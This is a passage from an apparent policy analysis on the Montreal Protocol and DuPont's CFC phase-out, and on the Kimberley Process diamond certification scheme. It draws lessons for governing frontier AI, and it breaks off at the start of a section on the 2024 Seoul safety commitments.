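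The U.S. government was also divided. In March 1987 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) noted that 28 countries had signed the Vienna Convention, a 1985 framework agreement on ozone that set no limits, but only six to eight had ratified it. The paper also asked how to match the limits to an "orderly and technologically feasible phase-in of substitutes" in the United States. The EPA wanted to eliminate the chemicals within about ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. In September governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and DuPont supported this because it expected stricter domestic rules otherwise.

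### March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three US senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its promise from the 1970s. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise in his reply on 4 March but added that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only member of the panel from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior management agreed within a week. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

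DuPont did not say when it would stop making CFCs, though it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put its CFC sales at $600 million a year. The suddenness of the announcement worried the company's allies, the businesses that owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment designed to run on CFCs. DuPont's head of external affairs had argued internally that if the company waited, another producer would announce first and take the credit. ICI was unimpressed, and one of its managers remarked that it had long been clear the chemicals would eventually disappear.

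### How the treaty works

The 1987 text required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and, in the version published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), to 50 percent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed. Production had a separate limit. Factories could exceed the 80 percent ceiling by up to a tenth of their 1986 output if the extra went to developing countries or allowed producers in different countries to consolidate their plants. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance for ten years.

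The treaty needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but they had to come from countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This was a better test than counting governments alone, because small countries could not meet it without the countries that were home to the major CFC makers.

The protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. After a year, members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and after about four years they could not import products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that kept to the protocol's limits were exempt. The restrictions discouraged free riding because a producing country that stayed out lost its largest customers instead of gaining from the restraint of others, and the loss grew with every country that joined.

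Members could also tighten the rules without a new treaty. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes a procedure called adjustment, which applies to chemicals already on the list. Two thirds of the members can vote to speed up a schedule, and the new schedule binds every member six months after formal notice, including those who voted against it. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

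The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to convert their industries. These countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their consumption was growing fast, and the treaty would have failed if they had stayed out. They had also asked for access to technology, but the industrial countries refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and its rivals. The fund's executive committee has 14 members and was stricter than many expected. At its third meeting, it rejected every work programme that the UN agencies and other implementing bodies submitted, because the programmes were confused and overlapped.

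The fund still operates, but its funding is uncertain. Its replenishment for 2024 to 2026 was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. A July 2026 record from the Ozone Secretariat shows that the treaty's technical panel estimated the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for the following three years. In November the members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

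### Three explanations for DuPont's change

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw substitutes as a better business than CFCs. The two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the engineering skill or the capital to make them. Customers would not object much, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But only governments could give them a reason to buy the more expensive product. A hostile campaign text, *Du Pont*, quotes the director of DuPont's Freon division on the "tremendous market potential" that regulation would create.

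This account explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to a fight, but not why it moved in 1986. By 1980 it already had poor margins and a list of workable substitutes, and it responded by dropping the research. The basic CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, so the popular theory about expiring patents doesn't explain the timing either. The new factor in 1986 was the prospect of strict regulation, which the ozone hole had revived. The profit motive explains March 1988 even less well, since nothing about the price of refrigerants changed between the 4th and the 24th. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had made the real decision two years earlier and only accelerated it in 1988. They may be right, since a company planning a slow transition had reason to deny any urgency for as long as it could. But Heckert would hardly have signed that letter if he had expected to reverse himself within three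 weeks.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem. Haas says this network influenced the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for other governments and firms. The dates in March 1988 fit this explanation well. DuPont later told a House committee that it had acted voluntarily on the panel's science, more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out.

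But ICI, Atochem and the American users of CFCs could read the same report, and most users went on defending the 1987 limits. Falkner adds that the panel prescribed no policy and that its evidence against CFCs was not yet conclusive. The treaty itself fits Haas's argument poorly, because the negotiators in 1987 had agreed not to consider the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's respect for the science also varied by product. In 1991 its executives cited new ozone measurements in urging the EPA to phase out CFCs sooner, while the company was still defending some of its own ozone-depleting substitutes against regulation. Science could also influence DuPont by changing what it expected from Congress, so the dates alone cannot show whether the science persuaded the company or it acted on commercial foresight.

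Falkner focuses more on how much the companies could control than on DuPont's motives. He argues that they had real power because governments depended on them to say which substitutes were feasible and how soon. But that power was divided, and what happened to each use of CFCs after 1987 supports his argument.

Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and both they and the chemical companies had said it was especially hard to replace. The electronics firms had no close ties to the chemical industry and were used to changing their processes. They switched to other cleaning methods or stopped cleaning the boards, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The decline destroyed what Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. European aerosol makers, too, passed over the chemical companies'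 substitute and chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper.

Refrigeration manufacturers, by contrast, had long worked closely with the chemical companies and mostly waited for them to supply a new gas. Greenpeace had to find a nearly bankrupt East German firm, DKK Scharfenstein, to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The design had about 90 percent of the German household market by 1996 but made no headway in North America, partly because of American safety rules.

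The producers were divided as well. The German company Hoechst got only about 0.5 percent of its turnover from CFCs and was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals anyway. In April 1989 it set 1995 as its target for ending production, and it stopped in 1994. Its early date weakened ICI's and Atochem's case for more time and helped Germany move the European Community from reluctance to leadership.

DuPont had also planned to stop making CFCs in 1994. American carmakers then pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and DuPont continued production for another year at the US government's request. By this time, the company's own schedule was stricter than its home state wanted.

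Falkner's account is the most convincing for the years after 1987, when the treaty became effective. In the earlier period, the ozone hole most likely made regulation probable, and DuPont then supported the kind of regulation it was best placed to survive. Its expected profits would have had little influence if regulation had not already been likely, but if DuPont had not expected to profit, it might well have kept fighting, as other companies soon did over a different chemical.

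### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a fumigant that kills pests in soil. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of it, almost 40 percent of the world total, and half of the US amount went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Gareau cites an estimate that each 10 percent cut in emissions could help the ozone layer as much as completing the CFC phase-out up to three years earlier. Members of the protocol added methyl bromide to their list of controlled substances in 1992 and eventually agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005.

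The methyl bromide industry was also concentrated. Gareau names five producers, in the United States, France and Israel, and one of them, Atochem, also made CFCs. Unlike the CFC producers, they had no replacement to sell. The treaty's technical committees had relied on industry experts since the CFC negotiations, and those experts had helped find solutions for CFCs. On the methyl bromide committee, however, producers and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. In 1998 the committee nonetheless found alternatives for 95 percent of uses.

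The growers won their exemptions because the test for methyl bromide was looser than the test for CFCs. A country could keep using CFCs after the deadline only if the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government needed to show only that going without would cause "a significant market disruption". American officials argued that strawberry growers would lose sales to foreign competitors. When other members resisted in 2003, the American delegate warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported the treaty. Gareau counts this among the threats to withdraw. The members gave way and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, roughly two fifths of what the country had used for all purposes in 1991. By 2009 the United States had more than 90 percent of the world's exemptions.

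The two cases differ in other ways. Farmers had more support in Congress than makers of circuit boards did, and scientists lowered their estimate of methyl bromide's effect on ozone by almost half during the negotiations, which made delay easier to defend. The norm was also effective eventually, since the last American exemptions for crops were for 2016. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that concentration helps. The strawberry growers were a fragmented industry, but their suppliers were as concentrated as the CFC makers and still resisted.

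### Profitable successors

DuPont and its competitors replaced CFCs with two families of chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine but do between 2 and 10 percent as much damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. The most widely used, HFC-134a, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

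Companies that had helped to end CFCs now defended HCFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them, and it told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. ICI put more of its effort into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. Governments soon took negotiating positions that matched their own companies' products. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs while Europe held back, but by the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs sooner than the Americans did. France, the home of Atochem, sided with the United States. The London meeting set only a voluntary end date of 2040. Later meetings made the phase-out binding and brought it forward to 2020, with another ten years for servicing old equipment.

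The same thing happened a generation later with HFCs. In October 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires most countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, and its American competitor Honeywell both supported the amendment and held patents on the next generation of refrigerants. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The companies' interest in new products has therefore helped the treaty twice, but the first time it also made much of the cooling industry dependent on chemicals that governments then spent decades removing.

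### Smugglers and unreported factories

CFCs became more valuable as they became scarcer. DeSombre attributes the black market of the 1990s partly to how governments chose to implement the treaty. The United States, for instance, taxed CFCs, which raised their legal price. Developing countries could still produce them cheaply until 2010. In Miami, smuggled refrigerant was reportedly second only to cocaine in value among illegal imports. In 1997, the treaty's members responded by requiring licences for CFC trade.

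A more serious breach came after 2010, when production for most uses should have ended everywhere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Old foam and equipment leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should have been shrinking. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11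 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China's government began inspecting foam factories. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, which was close to their level before the increase. The home state's enforcement worked once outsiders had located the problem, but this took about six years from the first increase.

The small number of producers made the treaty possible in 1987, but by the 2010s small factories could make an illegal and fairly simple chemical for local customers, and DuPont and ICI could have done nothing about it. One remaining gap in the rules is that the limits do not cover controlled chemicals that companies use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that delegates postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

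### What frontier AI has in common with CFCs

Frontier AI shares several features with the CFC industry of 1986 that helped to get the treaty started. A few companies dominate it, and their scientists often know more about the hazards than regulators do. Scientists still dispute the extent of the danger. American developers worry, as DuPont did, that domestic rules will cause them to lose business to foreign competitors. Their interests also differ enough that one of them might break with the others. Within months of the treaty's adoption, 13 CFC producers set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of the new chemicals, while competing fiercely to sell them. AI developers could share safety tests on similar terms.

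Above all, frontier AI lacks a substitute product. DuPont's customers wanted cooling, which didn't depend on the chlorine that harmed the ozone layer, so chemists could remove the chlorine and the company could sell the new coolant at a higher price. With an advanced AI model, the dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Narrower norms are closer to the CFC case, because a developer can train a model to refuse help with biological weapons and lose hardly any customers, though it cannot charge five times as much for the safer version. A limit on capability itself looks more like the methyl bromide case, with a few producers that have nothing else to sell, users who fear foreign competition, and a home government that takes their side.

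The commercial stakes also differ. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and were an ageing, low-margin business. For OpenAI and Anthropic, advanced models are almost the whole business. Google, like Hoechst, could more easily afford a restriction, but it has no new product that a restriction would make more valuable.

Trade limits would also work less well for AI. Customs officers can open containers of CFCs and refrigerators, though smugglers still got some through. Anyone with an internet connection can copy an open-weight model across a border in hours. Violations would also be harder to detect. The atmosphere mixes CFCs so thoroughly that a few dozen monitoring stations can expose a factory that no government has reported, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace. A large data centre is visible from the air and draws a great deal of power, but from outside it looks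 the same whatever model is training inside.

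## The Kimberley Process and De Beers

The Kimberley Process is an international scheme for certifying that rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds have not funded rebel armies. Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups began negotiating it in 2000, and it took effect in January 2003. It is a hybrid regime, in which states and companies each carry out part of the rules. De Beers, which then dominated the diamond trade, did much to create it. The company has since lost much of its market share, so the scheme also gives some evidence of how a norm fares when its most powerful corporate supporter declines.

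### Diamonds and war

In some countries diamonds lie in deep volcanic pipes and take heavy machinery to mine, while in others they are scattered through sand and gravel, often in riverbeds, where people can dig for them with shovels and buckets. Bieri (2009), in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, notes that Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo have scattered deposits, often over areas too large for a government or a company to control. An armed group could take over the diggings and force people to work there. The stones were also easy to sell. GAO's *International Trade* (2002), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, described diamonds as easy to hide and virtually untraceable, and noted that people often used them instead of currency in arms deals.

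In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA had American support during the cold war. When that support ended, UNITA turned increasingly to diamonds and came to control close to 70 percent of the country's mines. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front, notorious for cutting off people's limbs and recruiting children, traded diamonds to Charles Taylor of Liberia for weapons and training.

Nobody knew what share of the world's diamond trade these "conflict diamonds" made up. Global Witness, a small campaign group in London, put it at about 15 percent for the mid to late 1990s. *Diamonds and Conflict* (Cook 2003), a report for Congress, gave a range of 3.7 to 15 percent of the trade's value in 2000. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so any later claim about how far the share has fallen relies on a very uncertain starting figure.

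### Why campaigners chose De Beers

The UN Security Council banned UNITA's diamonds in July 1998. That December, Global Witness published *A Rough Trade*, which accused De Beers and Belgium, among others, of trading in them anyway. In January 2000, a second group, Partnership Africa Canada, documented the role of diamonds in Sierra Leone's war.

De Beers was an obvious target because of its size. Bieri reports that it controlled up to 80 percent of the market for much of the twentieth century but lost market share in the 1990s to new mines in Russia, Australia and Canada. Wright, who led the British delegation to the talks, estimates in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2012) that almost two-thirds of the world's diamonds passed through the company's London office, but gives no year for the figure. Murdock, in *Polishing Up the Diamond Trade*, cites an analyst's estimate of 37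 percent for 2018, but also repeats a claim that De Beers controlled only about 8 percent of supply. The 8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the others and may measure something else.

De Beers was vulnerable because of the product it sold. *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Bone, 2012), written by De Beers's director of international relations, explains that the industry had sold diamonds for decades as symbols of love and commitment, and then learned that emotional messages could also be used against it. Someone buying an engagement ring pays largely for what the stone means, and a photograph of an amputee can change that meaning. A family buying a refrigerator in 1986, by contrast, wanted cold food and probably gave no thought to the gas inside.

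Industry officials told Bieri that they feared a repeat of the campaign against fur. The campaigners never called for a boycott, because it would have hurt Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, whose diamonds had nothing to do with the wars. They asked instead that customers have a right to know what they were buying. The threat of a boycott was still credible, and legislators had begun to take up the issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Conflict Diamonds* (2001) lists two bills that Representative Tony Hall introduced in 2000.

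De Beers may also have supported certification to protect its prices, which it had long kept high by limiting supply. Smuggled stones undermined those limits, so a certificate that shut them out would have suited the company even if no customer had complained. This resembles Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" alliance, in which moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit support the same regulation, except that these campaigners had spent two years publicly accusing De Beers.

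### How the parties reached agreement

The first meeting of the Kimberley Process took place in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, and governments adopted its certification scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002. Political scientist Virginia Haufler attributes this speed largely to the concentration of the diamond industry. She also credits two emerging norms that reinforced each other, one on how companies should behave and one on international intervention in civil wars.

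Accounts by people who took part mostly support her argument about concentration. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who helped to found the scheme, wrote that because De Beers was willing to engage, the problem of uniting thousands of small family businesses barely arose. The industry set up a World Diamond Council to speak for it, but Wright calls this a "fig leaf". De Beers's staff sat quietly in the second row, decided matters during the breaks and pressed other firms to agree. Governments caused the delays. Negotiators had planned to finish by October 2001 but took a year longer, and their shared impatience brought the companies and campaigners closer together.

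But De Beers may have made the diamond industry what Olson called a "privileged" group, because it had enough at stake to do most of the work of organising the others. Frontier AI is concentrated in several rival companies, and none of them can settle the industry's position alone.

In *The Power of Socialization*, Kantz argues that neither business power nor social learning alone explains the talks. The industry was socialized, meaning that it took on the expectations of governments and campaigners, and it also socialized them. Kantz adds that this was possible only because of structural power, which comes from a company's market position, and discursive power, which comes from influence over how people describe a problem. On this view, the industry did more than surrender to pressure, but a weaker industry could not have taught or learned as much.

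There is some evidence of learning. Many delegations kept the same members for three years, and campaigners who had accused De Beers came to know its officials by their first names. In October 2004, after the wars had ended and the scheme was running, Partnership Africa Canada gave a presentation on the poverty of small-scale miners. Most governments showed little interest, but De Beers's representatives approached the campaigners over lunch and proposed a joint conference, which led to a new organisation, the Diamond Development Initiative. No boycott was looming by then, so fear alone is a poor explanation for the offer. Concern for the image of diamonds could still explain it, since that concern outlasted the wars.

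### What happens to a stone

When a digger finds a diamond in a river in Sierra Leone, the government has to keep records that follow it from the mine to the office that issues certificates. Officials there pack it with other stones in a tamper-proof container and attach a certificate that describes the contents but does not identify individual stones. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), the European Union's law applying the scheme, defines the certificate as a forgery-resistant document that identifies a shipment.

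When a container of rough diamonds arrives in Antwerp, officials check its seal and certificate. The European Commission (2002) explained that importing countries would refuse rough diamonds without a certificate from a participating country, and that exports to countries outside the scheme would be banned. Each participant writes these rules into its own law, so a trader who breaks them can face criminal charges. Joining is voluntary, but as with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, a country that stays out has hardly anyone to trade rough diamonds with. The scheme began with 37 states and the European Commission. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

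The certificate no longer covers a stone once a cutter has polished it, as IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) warned jewellery buyers. After that, the industry relies on its own system of warranties. Every seller gives the buyer a written statement that the diamonds comply with the scheme, and diamond exchanges can expel a trader who fails to do so. The GAO criticised this arrangement before it began, because the industry would be monitoring itself from the first foreign port to the final sale. The World Diamond Council has since revised the warranty. *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that the new version covers rough and polished stones and jewellery, and that its transition period was due to end in September 2026.

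Only governments are full participants in the Kimberley Process. The World Diamond Council and the campaign groups attend as observers, without a vote. They have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests, because they sit in most of the working groups, where much of the decision-making happens. They also join the teams that review how countries apply the rules. A team normally has three government officials, one person from industry and one from a campaign group.

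The scheme had no monitoring until October 2003, when participants agreed to annual reports, voluntary review visits and special missions to countries under serious suspicion. Every participant except Venezuela invited a review visit between 2004 and 2007, but the quality of the reviews varied. In 2008 a team of nine went to Guinea, whose official diamond exports had grown by 600 percent in two years, almost certainly because of smuggling. The team spent less than two hours outside the capital and took almost 11 months to produce its report. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that too many visits were "tick-box" exercises.

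Participants decide by consensus, so any government can block a decision. The scheme still disciplined members in its early years. It expelled the Republic of Congo in 2004 because the country could not account for the stones it exported, and it suspended Lebanon for failing to pass the necessary law. Both later returned. But these were fairly minor traders without powerful allies among the participants, and the next serious case was harder.

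### Marange

In 2006 prospectors discovered a large diamond field at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, and 15,000 to 20,000 unlicensed miners rushed there. In October 2008 the government sent in more than 800 soldiers. Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010) reports that the operation led to more than 200 deaths and that soldiers then mined the fields themselves or forced residents, including children, to do it. The soldiers also smuggled stones out through Mozambique.

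A Kimberley mission found in mid-2009 that Zimbabwe was breaking the scheme's minimum requirements. Campaigners asked for Zimbabwe's expulsion, but participants banned exports only from Marange and gave the government six months to withdraw the army and curb smuggling. In June 2010 the scheme's monitor declared that Zimbabwe had met the requirements, while human rights groups were still reporting torture and rape. Most African members, India, China and Russia wanted to lift the ban, but the United States, Canada and Australia opposed this. They compromised on two supervised auctions.

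The scheme's founding document was part of the problem because it defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. At Marange a government committed the violence, so the stones did not qualify, and the scheme could act only on smuggling and weak controls.

The companies were divided too. The head of the World Diamond Council publicly called for the release of a Zimbabwean researcher whom the government had arrested for reporting abuses. Rapaport, an American trading network, told its more than 10,000 members to boycott the auctions and threatened to expel those who took part. But a recently formed company from Surat, the Indian cutting centre, bought 83 percent of the stones at the first sale. Twenty years earlier De Beers might have deterred such a buyer. By 2010 there were too many independent buyers, especially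 in Asia, for De Beers or Rapaport to keep the stones off the market.

In June 2011 the scheme's chair endorsed further sales from Marange without consensus. *The Lion that Didn't Roar* (Davidson 2016) describes how the campaign groups walked out of the meeting in Kinshasa but stayed in the organisation. Global Witness left that December, and Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left in December 2017. The two groups had done more than anyone to create the norm, and their research had prompted several of the scheme's investigations. Other groups remained as observers, and certification continued as before.

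### Russia and the fight over the definition

Alrosa, a Russian state-owned company, is one of the world's largest diamond miners. *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that Russian diamonds make up about a third of world production and help pay for the war against Ukraine. Under the Kimberley definition, these diamonds are conflict-free because a government sells them. *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule to prevent members from even discussing the matter.

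The G7 countries therefore acted outside the scheme. From January 2024 they banned diamonds imported directly from Russia, and from that March they began to extend the bans to Russian stones cut in other countries. This required them to know where a polished stone had come from, which they could not learn from a Kimberley certificate. Other members of the scheme can still legally trade Russian stones among themselves with a valid certificate, even though the G7 countries ban the same diamonds.

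Reformers have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, and came close in 2019. The proposal at the November 2025 meeting in Dubai covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private military companies, but not by governments. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it for that omission. African producers said that including governments would threaten their sovereignty. Thirty countries supported the text, too few for it to pass. Participants also failed to agree on a chair for 2026, and the United States did not attend.

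India eventually took the chair and held the next annual meeting in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for an immediate decision on a new definition of conflict diamonds. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the meeting did not reach one and that the question passes to Ghana in 2027. The meeting adopted four administrative decisions, including a budget for the secretariat and the choice of Armenia as chair for 2028.

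The industry has therefore often wanted a stronger scheme than governments would accept. Bone, writing for De Beers, favoured majority voting, a permanent secretariat and explicit wording on human rights, but only the secretariat has been established. Companies had a lasting commercial reason to keep the certificate credible, and governments blocked the changes, which counts against the theory that norms in concentrated industries weaken because companies lose interest. The industry's support for reform was still limited, since the definition of conflict diamonds it backed in 2025 would have kept Russian stones, a third of the world's supply, in the legal trade.

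### The claim of less than 1 percent

Defenders reply that the scheme did what its founders intended. Bin Sulayem, who had chaired the scheme for the United Arab Emirates, writes in *Indispensable integrity* that conflict diamonds fell from between 4 and 15 percent of the market to consistently below 1 percent. South Africa's mining minister said in 2013 that 99 percent of traded diamonds were conflict-free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*, 2013). That figure seems to come from the Kimberley Process itself, which, Davidson explains, bases it on statistics its members submit.

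Part of the fall would have happened without the scheme, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the first certificate was issued. Wright concedes that they may have ended for other reasons, but argues that the scheme makes it much harder to finance a similar war in future, which is plausible but difficult to test. The figure also depends on the definition of a conflict diamond, which excludes the Marange stones. If the definition included diamonds that finance a government's war, Russian diamonds alone would raise the figure to about a third.

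Bin Sulayem describes the Russian problem as a limit of the scheme's mandate rather than a flaw in its structure, and defends consensus as "the price of a sovereign buy-in". But requiring consensus also stops members from changing the mandate, so the mandate's limits are hard to separate from the scheme's structure.

Refusing trade can also do harm. The scheme barred the Central African Republic from exporting diamonds for about a decade and readmitted it in November 2024. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition says the embargo fuelled smuggling and violence because few other measures accompanied it. The scheme's members have found it easier to act against rebels, who have no seat at its meetings, than against each other.

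### Diamonds without mines

Laboratory-grown diamonds have meanwhile reduced the value of the Kimberley certificate. Factories began selling gem-quality ones widely in the early 2000s. They raise no concern about funding rebels and need no certificate. Murdock reports that in May 2018 a one-carat mined diamond cost about $6,000 and a comparable laboratory-grown one about $4,200. De Beers then began selling laboratory-grown diamonds at $800 a carat and presented them as cheap accessories, apparently to keep them separate from engagement rings. By February 2019, De Beers was reporting that wholesale prices for laboratory-grown stones had fallen by up to 60 percent.

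These producers are unusual outsiders because they don't violate the norm, yet they take business from the companies that accepted it. The mining industry has responded by trying to control what the new stones are called. The World Diamond Council wants the Kimberley Process to call them "synthetic". *France and Botswana Sign Declaration Reserving the Word 'Diamond' for Natural Stones* (Dybis, 2026) covers a declaration of November 2026 with the same aim. Bone's point about emotion applies here too, because the miners are again defending what a stone means. An ethical certificate helps them do that, but it cannot make up for a price difference of that size.

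### What a similar regime for AI would need

Haufler doubted that the Kimberley model would suit even other minerals that finance wars, because the diamond market is so unusual and because weak governments undermine the border controls the model depends on. Wright had similar doubts because insiders had tailored the rules to their own unusual trade. A comparable regime for AI would first need something to certify. An AI model is in one way easier to identify than a diamond, because a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, stays the same for an exact copy and changes if anyone alters a single parameter. But a customer who trains the model a little further produces a new file with a new hash, much as a cutter turns a certified rough stone into a polished one that the certificate no longer covers.

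It is also harder to decide what an AI certificate should certify. A Kimberley certificate records a fact about who controlled the mine. An AI certificate might have to state that a model is safe enough to release, which experts dispute, or at least that its developer ran certain tests. Advanced chips are more like diamonds, because they are valuable physical objects and few companies make them. A chip's certificate could record who bought it and where it went, but not what the buyer trained on it.

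Somebody would then have to check the certificate. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, so customs has no shipment to inspect. Contracts are the nearest equivalent to a border check. A cloud company could refuse to host an uncertified model, and a bank or hospital could demand a warranty from its supplier. The GAO's objection to the diamond warranties would apply to these warranties too, unless someone outside the industry could audit them. Open-weight models, which need no supplier, would escape this check as well.

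Finally, states would have to turn uncertified products away. A few states could matter more than all the rest. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) notes that India cuts and polishes more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds, so a lapse by Indian customs would do far more damage than one by most other members. In AI, the countries that host the chip makers and large cloud companies are in a similar position.

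Diamond importers could easily refuse uncertified stones in 2003, because even campaigners estimated that at least 85 percent of the supply was conflict-free, and one good stone can replace another. A government that rejected an uncertified AI model might give up the best one available while its rivals kept using it. Its choice would be closer to the one over Russian diamonds, on which Kimberley members have never agreed.

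A certificate meant to keep criminals from buying dangerous AI services could probably attract wide support, because criminals would have no part in negotiating it. A certificate meant to restrain frontier developers would require the United States and China to act against their own companies, and either country could block it under a consensus rule. A two-thirds vote, which the Montreal Protocol uses to tighten existing limits, would remove that veto, but a government with frontier developers at home might well refuse to join without one. In that case, the drafters would need to write a broad definition into the first text, because they could not count on widening it later.

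## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the pledges that followed

The Montreal Protocol and the Kimberley Process reached companies through national laws. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, directly persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to set and publish limits on the risks of their most capable models. None of the 16 had its headquarters in Britain, and the two from South Korea, Naver and Samsung, were not among the leading developers.

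Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others included Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four companies joined after the summit: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government added names to the official list on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

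Britain had asked for more at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul request for safety policies was easier to grant. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones. Those three could sign without changing much, and the other companies had about nine months to write their own.

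Twenty-seven countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a separate statement saying they would try to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. These thresholds would have given everyone a common standard for judging the companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that there was still no common standard more than two years later, so each company still set its own limits.

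### What the companies promised

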